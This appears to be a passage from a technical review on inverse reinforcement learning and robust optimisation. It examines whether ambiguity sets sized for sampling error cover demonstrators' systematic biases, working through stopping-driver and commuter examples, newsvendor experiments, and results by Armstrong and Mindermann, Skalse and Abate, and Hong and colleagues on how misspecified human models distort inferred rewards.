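Planning for the worst-case value lost more than a third of the improvement that ordinary training achieved. The simple regret version recovered most of that loss but still fell short of GRPO. The refined version spreads its correction over several responses and increases $\delta$ as the model moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tuned its settings using the stronger reward model, so a user with only the original reward model may see a smaller gain.

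## Whether a set sized for sampling error also covers systematic bias

A user who builds an ambiguity set around recorded behaviour may hope that it contains both how the demonstrator actually behaves and how they would behave without mistakes. A radius chosen from the sample size accounts only for the actual behaviour. The record is a sample of that behaviour, so the centre of the set approaches it as data accumulate, and a suitable radius covers the remaining difference. The calculation does not involve the intended behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds if the set contains the "true demonstrator policy", by which they mean the policy that produced the recordings, including any missed turns.

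### A driver who stops half a metre late

Suppose a driver means to stop exactly at a line but misjudges the length of the car, and so stops half a metre past it on average. If $A$ is the intended position, the actual position is

$$B=A+0.5+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 that averages zero. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the intended and the actual behaviour is exactly 0.5. Pairing each stop with the position the driver intended gives a transport plan with an average distance of $\mathbb{E}|0.5+\eta|=0.5$. No plan can do better, because the average distance moved is never less than the difference between the two averages, which is also 0.5. The sample size does not appear anywhere in this argument.

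If the noise is uniform, a ball of radius $2/\sqrt N$ around $N$ recorded stops contains the actual behaviour with probability above 99.9% at every sample size, by a standard inequality for cumulative distributions. The driver always intends to stop at the same position, so the distance from the record to the intended behaviour is the average recorded overshoot.

| Recorded stops | Radius (metres) | Chance that the ball contains the intended behaviour |
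|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 93% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.20 | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | practically zero |

Beyond 64 stops, $r$ is below 0.25, and every ball that contains the actual behaviour excludes the intended one. The two behaviours are 0.5 apart, so if the actual behaviour lies within $r$ of the centre, the intended behaviour lies at least $0.5-r$ from the centre, which is more than $r$.

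If the learner loses one point per metre between its own stop and the driver's, it stops at the median of the record, about 0.5 metres past the line, whatever the radius. With 1,000 stops, its average loss on the record is about 0.25, and the certificate is about 0.31 if the adversary can move stops anywhere along the road. The certificate correctly bounds the average distance to where the driver stops, but the learner is 0.5 metres from where the driver meant to stop.

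With only ten stops, the certificate is about 0.88, high enough to bound both distances, but the learner still stops half a metre late. The certificate is an adequate warning because the ball contains the intended behaviour, but this does not correct the mistake.

### The commuter's missed turns in three kinds of set

The other sets behave similarly. Suppose the commuter always means to use road A but misses the turn on one morning in ten, and the record shows exactly 90% A and 10% B. For each kind of set, the table compares a 95% radius with the distance from this record to a commuter who always takes A. The moment set uses average travel time and Hoeffding's inequality. For the KL ball, a standard large-sample rule for three outcomes gives a radius of about $3/N$. The Wasserstein ball uses unit distances between roads.

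| Set | Distance to "always A" | Radius, 20 mornings | Radius, 200 mornings | Excludes "always A" from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment set | 1 minute | 3.0 minutes | 0.96 minutes | 185 mornings |
| KL ball | 0.105 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 29 mornings |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 240 mornings |

After a year of working days, all three sets rule out the commuter who never misses the turn.

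A moment set can keep the intended behaviour however long the record grows, if the bias leaves every listed average unchanged. Suppose a driver stops half a metre late when going downhill and half a metre early when going uphill, equally often. If the only feature is the average stopping position, the set will usually include a driver who always stops at the line. But it also includes drivers who miss by ten metres in both directions, so having the intended behaviour in the set helps the user little.

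KL balls have the opposite weakness, because they exclude any demonstrator who takes an action missing from the record. If no recorded stop is exactly at the line, no KL ball around the record contains a driver who stops there.

### Adding the size of the bias to the radius

The obvious remedy is a larger ball. Proposition 4.4 of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues already allows for one. They distinguish the distribution that produced the training data, $P_{\text{in}}$, from the distribution the guarantee is about, $P_{\text{out}}$, and assume that the Wasserstein distance between them is at most $\varepsilon_0$. The ball then contains $P_{\text{out}}$ with the chosen confidence if its radius is at least

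$$\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_N(\beta).$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the distance from the record to $P_{\text{out}}$ is at most the sampling error plus $\varepsilon_0$. More data shrink $\varepsilon_N(\beta)$ but do not change $\varepsilon_0$.

For the late-stopping driver, setting $\varepsilon_0=0.5$ keeps the intended behaviour in the ball at every sample size. With 1,000 stops, the certificate rises from 0.31 to 0.81, which is above the learner's true miss of 0.5 metres. As before, the learner's choice does not change.

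The proposition requires $\varepsilon_0$ to be "a known constant". Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduce it for measurement noise, and their example is noise that never exceeds a fixed size. A position sensor with a published accuracy meets this requirement, but there is no such figure for a human demonstrator. The learner can't estimate $\varepsilon_0$ from the data either, because a driver who aims for the line and overshoots by half a metre produces the same data as one who aims half a metre past it. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the held-out stops contain the same overshoot.

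Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources*, study the more general problem of a user whose data come from a distribution similar to the one of interest. They split the gap into a statistical error and a distribution shift, and prove that a user who knows nothing about the size of the shift gets no better guarantees by using the biased data. By that reasoning, a learner with only biased demonstrations and no known limit on the bias has no guarantee about the intended behaviour.

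One method uses several biased sources. The user states a belief about how far each source lies from the target, builds a ball of that radius around each, and plans for the worst distribution in the intersection. Suppose one driver stops half a metre past the line on average, another stops half a metre short, and the user believes each is within 0.5 of the target. Two distributions within 0.5 of each other can't have averages that differ by more than 0.5, so any distribution in both balls must have an average of zero. By symmetry, the learner stops at the line. Allowing for sampling error widens the range of possible averages only slightly.

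The intersection can correct the bias, which a single larger ball cannot, but only if the demonstrators err in different directions. If a second driver also stops half a metre late, the second ball lies in almost the same place as the first. The general computational problem is also NP-hard, and becomes manageable only when the number of sources or dimensions is fixed.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds flawed experts to an optimal one and treats their behaviour as further constraints on the reward. These constraints can narrow the set of possible rewards, but sometimes they leave it unchanged. The approach starts from an optimal expert, which a learner doesn't have if all its demonstrators share a bias.

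### Undoing a known distortion

Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, object that enlarging the ball can make the learner far too cautious, because the larger ball may contain distributions very unlike the true one. They start from the same problem as in the late-stopping driver example, where a growing sample of corrupted data converges to the corrupted distribution instead of the true one. A user who knows how the corruption works, however, has an alternative to enlarging the ball.

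Write $T$ for the operation that turns a clean distribution $F$ into its corrupted version. Hsieh and Gan's set is

$$\{F:\ W_1(T(F),\hat P)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The set contains every clean distribution whose corrupted version under $T$ lies close to the recorded data. Since $T$ accounts for the corruption, the radius only has to account for sampling error.

For the driver, $T$ moves each stop half a metre forward and adds the random noise. Applying $T$ to a driver who always aims for the line gives exactly the actual behaviour, so the set contains the intended behaviour whenever an ordinary ball would contain the actual one. Applying it to a driver who aims 20 centimetres past the line gives stops 20 centimetres beyond the actual ones, and a long enough record rules this out. The learner therefore stops close to the line, and more data bring it closer.

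This approach requires the user to know $T$. If the user includes the random noise but omits the half-metre shift, then as data accumulate, the set shrinks around a driver who aims half a metre past the line, and the learner becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Some users do know how noise entered their data, for instance because they added it themselves to protect privacy. Hsieh and Gan's finding that noise can be an advantage also requires conditions such as noise that leaves the average unchanged, whereas a systematic overshoot shifts the average.

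### Tolerating choices that are nearly optimal

Instead of changing the set, the learner can change the loss so that it forgives imperfect choices. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues do this for demonstrators with bounded rationality, who settle for a decision that costs up to $\delta$ more than the best one because finding the best would take too much effort. Their bounded-rationality loss is

$$\ell_\theta(\delta;s,x)=\max\big\{\ell^{s}_\theta(s,x)-\delta,\ 0\big\},$$

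where $\ell^{s}_\theta$ is the suboptimality loss. It is zero for any decision within $\delta$ of the best, and otherwise counts only the cost beyond $\delta$. The robust version is still a finite conic program when costs are linear.

The commuter in the toll example values time at a dollar a minute and takes B only by missing a turn. Each morning on B costs $6 more than a morning on A. With $\delta=0$, only a value of 40 cents a minute explains the whole record, while with $\delta=6$, every value from zero to a dollar does. That range includes the correct value, but the loss gives the learner no reason to prefer it.

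In practice nobody is likely to know $\delta$. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest estimating it together with $\theta$, by finding the smallest $\delta$ for which some candidate cost makes the loss zero on every recorded decision. This $\delta$ equals the minimum, over candidate costs, of the largest suboptimality loss in the record. They recommend this method only when there is no measurement noise and the true cost is among the candidates.

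Even then, the smallest $\delta$ that fits may be far below the real one. For the toll record it is zero, because at 40 cents a minute A and B cost the same. The method would infer that the commuter is perfectly rational and values time at 40 cents a minute, when in fact the commuter values it at a dollar and makes $6 mistakes, which fits the record too.

This loss was not designed to correct mistakes. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues argue that what the observer should predict depends on the source of the imperfection. If a measurement is faulty, the observer should filter out the error and predict what the demonstrator really did. If the demonstrator is boundedly rational, the suboptimal choice was real, and the observer should predict similar choices in future. Their introduction mentions a marketing executive who studies sales figures and a transport planner who measures traffic. A planner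 forecasting traffic on road B should count the drivers who take it by mistake, but a navigation app should not recommend the road because of them.

If the goal is to predict suboptimal choices, the training data and the target have the same distribution, so $\varepsilon_0$ is zero and the usual statistical radius is enough. But the certificate then gives no guarantee about the intended behaviour.

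The experiment shows the difference between these goals clearly because it reuses the simulated demonstrators from the earlier test with noisy responses. The learner now has to predict new responses that are as imperfect as the recorded ones, rather than exact optimal responses. It is also given a limit on how far from optimal the responses can be ($\delta=1$). The table compares it with a learner that has neither a ball nor a tolerance. Both learn from ten decisions, and the figures are averages over 100 simulated problems.

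| Variables of each kind | Suboptimality, no ball or tolerance | Suboptimality, robust with tolerance | Predictability, no ball or tolerance | Predictability, robust with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The suboptimality figures are too small to include the tolerated cost of up to 1, so they presumably measure only the excess. The robust learner cut this excess by 29% to 44%. Yet across all the sizes tested, the simpler learner almost always predicted the demonstrators' decisions slightly better, although prediction was the stated aim. The comparison doesn't show how much the ball contributed, because it changes two things at once and only the robust learner was given $\delta$.

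### Naming the bias

A Wasserstein ball extends equally in every direction. If the user knows which way the demonstrator tends to err, a set that extends only in that direction can do better. Suppose studies show that drivers of this type of car stop between 0 and 0.6 metres beyond where they intend to. If a long record shows an average stop 0.5 metres past the line, the intended position must lie between 0.1 metres short of the line and 0.5 metres past it. The learner minimises its largest possible error by stopping in the middle of that range, 0.2 metres past the line. With a ball of radius $\varepsilon_0=0.6$, which is based on the same studies but ignores the direction of the error, the learner stops 0.5 metres past the line.

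The same construction works for a discount rate, a noise level or an attitude to risk. For each value in a plausible range, the learner infers what the demonstrator intended, then plans for the worst of these inferred intentions. The quality of the plan depends on choosing the right bias to model. A range of overshoots doesn't help if the driver actually stops short because they can't see the line well.

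*Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) models the demonstrator's bias as an ambiguity set. The demonstrators are power system operators who schedule electricity supply by planning for the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The method infers the size of that ball from their schedules, and a larger ball means a more cautious operator. The paper derives the exact conditions under which the inferred size matches the real one, and identifies three extreme cases that may prevent the method from working well. In simulations on a small test network and an 11-zone model of New York's grid, the method recovered the operators' caution. It infers only the ball's size, not the operators' costs, which makes the problem much easier than IRL, where the reward is also unknown.

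Some learners represent every human error with a single parameter, usually written $\beta$, where a lower value means more random choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this on simulated people with systematic biases, comparing a fitted $\beta$ with a default value of 1 and a perfect model of the bias. For myopic people, who give too little weight to the future, fitting $\beta$ improved the rewards learned from comparisons between two options. But $\beta$ can't represent the direction of an error. Lowering it lets the late-stopping driver's positions vary more around the best one, but the best position stays half a metre past the line.

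The same paper points out that a bias may affect some kinds of feedback and not others, so a robot could choose an unaffected kind. A false belief about the dynamics distorts demonstrations, because people use that belief to plan. The commuter who thinks road C takes 35 minutes will never demonstrate it, but can correctly answer whether they would prefer a drive of 20 minutes or one of 30 without knowing about the bypass.

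A known bias can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can reach one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that models the optimism can infer which reward the person prefers. If the learner widens its set until both kinds of behaviour fit, it loses that information.

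### Measuring the bias on tasks with a known reward

If nobody knows the bias, the user could measure it. The demonstrator performs some tasks whose reward is known, such as stopping at a line for a cash prize, and the learner compares their performance with the best possible. The result can serve as $\varepsilon_0$, as the range of a named bias or as an estimate of $T$. This works if the demonstrator makes the same kind of mistake when the reward is unknown.

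*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) similarly treats a person as a planner that takes a description of the world and a reward and returns a policy, and assumes that this planner stays the same across tasks. Many tasks therefore provide evidence about one planner. But even an unlimited number of tasks leaves an ambiguity, because a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. IRL usually avoids this problem by assuming that demonstrators are close to optimal. Tasks with known rewards would also resolve it, since they show whether the person is trying to raise or lower the reward.

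Calibrating a set on ordinary demonstrations does not ensure that it covers systematic bias. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* builds a set of cost parameters around an estimate and widens it until a chosen share of held-out decisions, say 90%, are optimal for some member of the set. The paper proves that about the same share of new decisions will also be optimal for some member. But each decision is optimal for the costs perceived by the person making it, which may differ from the true costs. To bound the loss under the true costs, the paper has to assume a limit $\sigma$ on the distance between the true costs and the average perceived ones. That limit plays the same role as $\varepsilon_0$, and the held-out decisions do not reveal it.

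This method helps when people err in different directions. In the paper's small example, people choose between two options, and their perceived costs are spread evenly around the true ones. Ordinary inverse optimisation finds compromise costs that make both options equally good, like the 40 cents a minute in the toll example, and may then recommend the worse option. A Wasserstein ball around the recorded decisions does not help, because the same compromise remains optimal for the robust problem. Planning for a range of costs around the compromise helps because the worse option has a higher worst-case cost within that range. In one version of the example, planning this way cut the average loss from 3.18 to zero.

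In larger simulations with 1,000 decision-makers, performance measured by the true costs improved by 20% to 30% on finding short routes and 40% to 57% on packing a knapsack. Each person misjudged each cost by a random factor between one half and two. The average factor was 1.25, so people overestimated costs as a group, but overestimating every cost by the same proportion doesn't change which route is cheapest. The simulations therefore contain a lot of individual error but very little shared bias that would mislead a learner.

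### How far people's orders fall from the optimum

Experiments with human subjects suggest that shared biases can be large. Some of the best measurements come from the newsvendor problem, where a seller orders stock before knowing demand and throws away whatever is left. The best order depends only on the price, the cost and the distribution of demand, so researchers can calculate it and compare it with what subjects order.

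In *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025), 192 students in Harbin played 50 rounds each and were paid according to their profits. In one of four conditions, each unit cost 9 tokens and sold for at most 12. Two sellers set prices, and the one with the higher price served a smaller market, where demand was equally likely to be anything from 10 to 90. With so little profit per unit, a seller should order well below the average demand of 50. Over 1,110 decisions, the higher-priced sellers ordered an average of 41.2 units, compared with the paper's optimum of 21.3.

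The paper's optimum corresponds to the median price that theory predicts. The best order would be 25.7 units at 11.2 tokens, the median price across sellers in this condition, and 30 units at the maximum price. Sellers therefore ordered at least 11 units too many on average, and probably more than 15. Risk aversion cannot explain the excess, because a risk-averse seller should order less.

Orders could range from 0 to 120. To compare this with a statistical radius, the table gives 95% tolerances for the average order, calculated in three ways.

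| Calculation | Tolerance (units) | Includes the paper's optimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, treating all 1,110 orders as independent | 4.9 | No |
| Hoeffding's inequality, with 12 independent groups of students | 47 | Yes |
| Observed variation between the 12 groups | 3.4 | No |

The orders are not independent, because the same 48 students placed them and played repeatedly within fixed groups of four. The estimate based on variation between groups allows for this, and it excludes even an optimum of 30. Only the very loose tolerance of 47 includes the intended behaviour, and with 67 groups it would no longer include the paper's optimum.

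The direction of the bias also depends on the profit per unit. When it was high, sellers should have ordered more than average demand, but they ordered too little. People's orders lie between the optimum and average demand, which researchers call the pull-to-centre effect. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) reviewed 24 papers and found that the effect was very stable across studies, but that the difference in its strength between high and low profit margins varied a lot.

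A set shaped like this bias does much better than a ball. In the other seven combinations of condition and market, average orders were between 38% and 91% of the way from the paper's optimum to average demand. Suppose a learner assumes the same range for the higher-priced sellers and sees only their average order of 41.2. It can then infer that the best order is between 10 and 36, a range that includes all three versions of the optimum. The range is wide because a seller who always orders close to 50 reveals little about the best order.

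Practice can shrink the bias, but recording more of the same behaviour can't. Students in the Harbin experiment showed no clear improvement during the second half of their 50 rounds. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* reports experiments in which people got far more experience, making decisions almost continuously, and this substantially reduced the effect and may have eliminated it. Repeated feedback on the same decision seemed to matter more than the chance to try many strategies. A bias measured in beginners may therefore overstate the bias in experts, and a user who has the choice could do more good by training the demonstrators before recording them.

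### When the intended behaviour falls inside by luck

Statistical radii are often much larger than the sampling error they are meant to cover, so they can also cover some bias. With ten stops, the driver's record is typically about 0.1 metres from the actual behaviour, while the radius is 0.63 metres. The ball can therefore contain behaviour up to about 0.53 metres from the actual behaviour, which is just enough to cover the half-metre overshoot. This margin falls to about 0.17 metres with 100 stops and about 0.05 metres with 1,000.

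Accidental coverage is therefore most likely when the sample is small, the bias is weak and the formula gives a large radius, as with the 12 groups of sellers. It can also persist in large samples when behaviour has many dimensions, because a Wasserstein radius that guarantees coverage then shrinks extremely slowly as the sample grows. A ball of that size may contain the intended behaviour only because it contains nearly everything, and the learner then makes little use of the demonstrations.

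Radii chosen by cross-validation are less likely to cover a systematic bias. They can be too small to cover the actual behaviour, as in the largest experiment by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, which leaves no margin for a bias.

A user who relies on this kind of luck will lose the protection as they collect more data, because the radius shrinks. To keep it, the user has to set a minimum radius based on measured human error. For the sellers in Harbin, that minimum would be about 20 units however many rounds they played, at least until practice improved their orders.

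## From an error about behaviour to an error about the reward

Even if a user has measured the demonstrator's bias and made the ambiguity set large enough to contain the intended behaviour, the learner doesn't know which member of the set is the intended one. The commuter's record, for example, is 90% A and 10% B. With all roads one unit apart, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around it contains a commuter who always takes A, one who takes B on 20% of mornings, and one who takes A on 90% of mornings and C on the rest. The learner has no reason in the record to choose one of them over the others. The record suggests that the commuter would prefer B to C if A were closed, but the third of these commuters evidently prefers C to B.

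The distance between two behaviours is also a poor guide to the distance between the rewards behind them. In the toll example, a commuter who values time at 41 cents a minute always takes A, and one who values it at 39 cents always takes B, so they never make the same choice even though their rewards are almost the same. Very different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, since every commuter who values time above 40 cents a minute takes A under the current tolls.

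### Separating aims from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could infer a person's aims and biases together from behaviour alone. They generously assume that the learner knows the dynamics and exactly what the person does in every state. They describe the person by a reward $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R)$ equals the observed policy $\pi$.

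Their Theorem 1 shows that every reward fits the policy $\pi$ given a suitable planner, such as one that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. More data can't help, because the learner already knows $\pi$. An earlier result about corrupted reward signals then implies that, whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward makes its regret at least half the maximum. With two roads, for example, choosing at random can lose the commuter an average of 1 point a morning, half the 2 points lost by the worst choice.

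A natural reply is that the learner should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and point out that three absurd explanations always fit. For a commuter who always takes road A, they are:

- The commuter wants nothing and takes A by reflex.
- The commuter wants to take A for its own sake, and does whatever brings the most immediate reward.
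- The commuter hates taking A, and always does whatever brings the least immediate reward.

Running any planner and reward pair that fits produces the policy, so a few extra lines turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A few more lines turn that program into one for any of the absurd pairs. The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most a constant $c$ longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so every sensible pair has an opposite that is about equally simple.

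Program length depends on the programming language, and some contrived language could give the true pair a one-character name. The theorem assumes a language in which operations like "take the best action" are short, which seems reasonable. The constant is a more serious weakness. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation just ten bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. The theorem doesn't rule out the true pair being that much shorter than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is longer, because it has to record the strength of every bias, but they state this as a conjecture.

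They also consider other measures of simplicity. If computing time counts as well as program length, the explanation by reflex is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but a mixture that uses one of these pairs in some states and another elsewhere can still meet the requirement.

People can often infer each other's aims and agree about them because, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, they share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as rational. In their example, Alice is playing poker and calls with a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both explanations fit her call, but the two rewards are exact opposites. An ambiguity set over behaviour contains no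 assumption that would decide between them, and changing its radius can't add one.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In practice, IRL methods assume a particular planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in that assumption matter when data are unlimited. The learner assumes a behavioural model $f$, but the demonstrator follows $g$, so the learner infers a reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. An error is weakly harmless if $\hat R$ always has the same optimal policies as $R^*$, and strongly harmless if $\hat R$ always ranks all policies in the same order as $R^*$.

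One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q$ is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and $\beta$ controls how random the choices are.

| What the learner assumes | Harmless in the weak sense | Harmless in the strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A different $\beta$ |
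| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different weight on entropy |
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing |

The commuter's missed turns are harmless in the weak sense. The commuter still takes road A most often, so a Boltzmann learner with a separate reward for each road ranks A first. It may wrongly rank B above C, though, which matters when A is closed. The bypass and bakery cases are not harmless in either sense, because the commuter's usual road isn't the best one.

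None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, even in the weak sense. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in either would leave the learned reward similar to the true one. Two years later, they proved that this is not guaranteed.

### How a small error can reverse the reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the harm with a distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how any policies compare, scale what remains to length one, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The regret from optimising one reward when the other is true is at most a constant times this distance.

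Suppose the commuter believes that road C takes 35 minutes and chooses noisily. A learner with a separate reward for each road then infers −30 for A, −40 for B and −35 for C, up to a constant. The correct value for C is −20 because of the bypass. The distance is 0.5. Following the learned reward adds 10 minutes a day to the commute, half the gap between the best and worst roads.

Skalse and Abate show in their Theorem 4 that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. (They call rewards at this distance nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle is 60 degrees.) Suppose the commuter can stop for coffee, and we raise the reward for entering the café by $0.90x$ and lower the reward for leaving, one step later, by $x$. With a discount factor of 0.90, the two changes cancel, so behaviour stays the same.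 With a factor of 0.91, the stop loses $0.01x$ in value, and a large enough $x$ can make this loss outweigh everything else.

Theorem 5 is similar but concerns the dynamics. On a slippery grid, a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If the rewards for going left are the negatives of these, trying to go right is optimal under both rewards. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right is still optimal under the first reward, but going left is optimal under the second.

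These rewards are strange, and a learner whose only features are travel time and tolls could not represent them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem if the true reward is still among them. Their definition is also worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards breaks the guarantee.

Small errors in the observed policy lead to a similar result with less unusual rewards. By Theorem 2, a model tolerates all such errors up to size $\delta$ exactly when rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. Theorem 3 shows that if the learner allows every reward of some fixed size, no continuous model has this property for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

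The problem arises when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent between options. Suppose the commuter chooses only between A and B, and takes A on 51% of mornings. Maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward of −0.004 per minute, but it would infer +0.004 if the share of A were 49%. The two behaviours are only 0.02 apart in Wasserstein distance, while the rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because adding the same large number to the rewards of both roads makes them large without changing any choice.

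On the drive to work, a nearly indifferent commuter loses almost nothing by taking the wrong road. An error in the reward matters more if the learner uses that reward elsewhere. For a trip where one route takes ten hours longer than the other, the predicted probability that the commuter takes the shorter route is 92% with a weight of −0.004 and 8% with a weight of +0.004.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

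Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$, so the rewards of two nearly indifferent commuters count as close. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence of the true policy $\pi^*$ from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$.

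They begin with a negative result about KL balls. For any problem with continuous actions, any recorded data and any positive radius, they construct a demonstrator whose policy stays inside a KL ball of that radius around the assumed policy, in every state and for every reward. The recorded actions are this demonstrator's most likely actions, yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible.

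In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The only recorded action is 1, so the learner infers a $\theta$ close to 1. The real demonstrator has a $\theta$ close to 0 but overrates a tiny interval around the recorded action by a factor of a billion. Narrowing the interval brings the two policies as close as desired. It also makes the recorded action extremely rare, so Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to matter in practice.

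Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

With plenty of data, the assumed model's average log loss at the true reward exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence, so the inferred reward can lower the loss by at most that amount. Because of the curvature, a reward far from the best fit would have a much higher loss, so the true reward must be nearby. The bound leaves out sampling error, since it assumes the correct human model would recover the true reward from the data.

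The bound gets looser as $c$ gets smaller. For maximum-entropy IRL with travel time as the only feature, the curvature is the variance of the predicted travel time, which is close to zero for a commuter who nearly always takes A. If the weight per minute lies between −1 and 1, $c$ is about 0.17, and a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the error in the weight to 0.34. If the weight can lie between −2 and 2, $c$ falls to about 0.001 and the limit rises to 4.2, which is more than the width of the range. Hong and colleagues also give a small navigation problem where the assumption fails, because going up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

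For a demonstrator with false beliefs about the dynamics, they bound the KL divergence by

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed transition probabilities for any state and action. A similar bound covers people who give too little weight to the future. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 75,000. Even a difference of 0.01 gives a bound of 750, which is no use when the unknown parameter lies between 1 and 4.

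In experiments, the inferred rewards were much more accurate than the bounds suggest. On three 8 by 4 grids, a simulated demonstrator could head for a goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The demonstrators underestimated that risk or undervalued future rewards, and the learner inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates. In the Lunar Lander game, the learner inferred the landing pad's location from 32 candidates, using data sets of 10,000 observations. In both settings, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward.

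Hong and colleagues also combined Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people into a single policy. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The reward error fell as the learner's model moved in stages from near-optimal play to this human policy. This is encouraging, but the last model was the human policy itself, so it was bound to fit. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, so few of the combinations of rewards that Skalse and Abate worry about could arise.

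*Human irrationality* reports tests on random decision problems and a simulated car in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may head for a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

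### What a radius in behaviour guarantees

These results give a condition under which an ambiguity set over behaviour limits the reward error. Suppose rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart always produce behaviours more than $\delta$ apart. Any two behaviours in a ball of radius $\delta/2$ are at most $\delta$ apart, so the rewards that produce them are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. If the ball contains the intended behaviour, a reward inferred from any behaviour in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

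However, the intended behaviour is optimal by definition, and optimal behaviour does not satisfy this condition. Even a set containing only the commuter who always takes A would allow every value of time of 40 cents a minute or more. To limit the reward error, the user has to restrict the possible rewards or assume that even the intended behaviour includes some randomness that depends on the reward.

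If a maximum-entropy commuter's rewards for roads A and B differ by at least 1, the commuter takes the preferred road on at least 73% of mornings. Commuters with opposite preferences are therefore at least 0.46 apart, so no ball with a radius below 0.23 contains both. A similar argument works for larger problems if the dynamics and discount factor are correct and the user can set upper and lower limits on how strongly the demonstrator cares about the choices, but the radius it allows may be tiny.

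Knowing which road the commuter prefers is also easier than knowing how strongly. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the difference between two roads' rewards is the difference between their log-probabilities. Raising B's share from 10% to 11% increases its log-probability by about 0.1, while raising C's share from 0.1% to 1.1% increases its log-probability by 2.4. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01 treats the two changes alike. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) measures policy error in log-probabilities. Its bound on the reward error multiplies this policy error by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and by coefficients that depend on how well the data cover the relevant states and actions.

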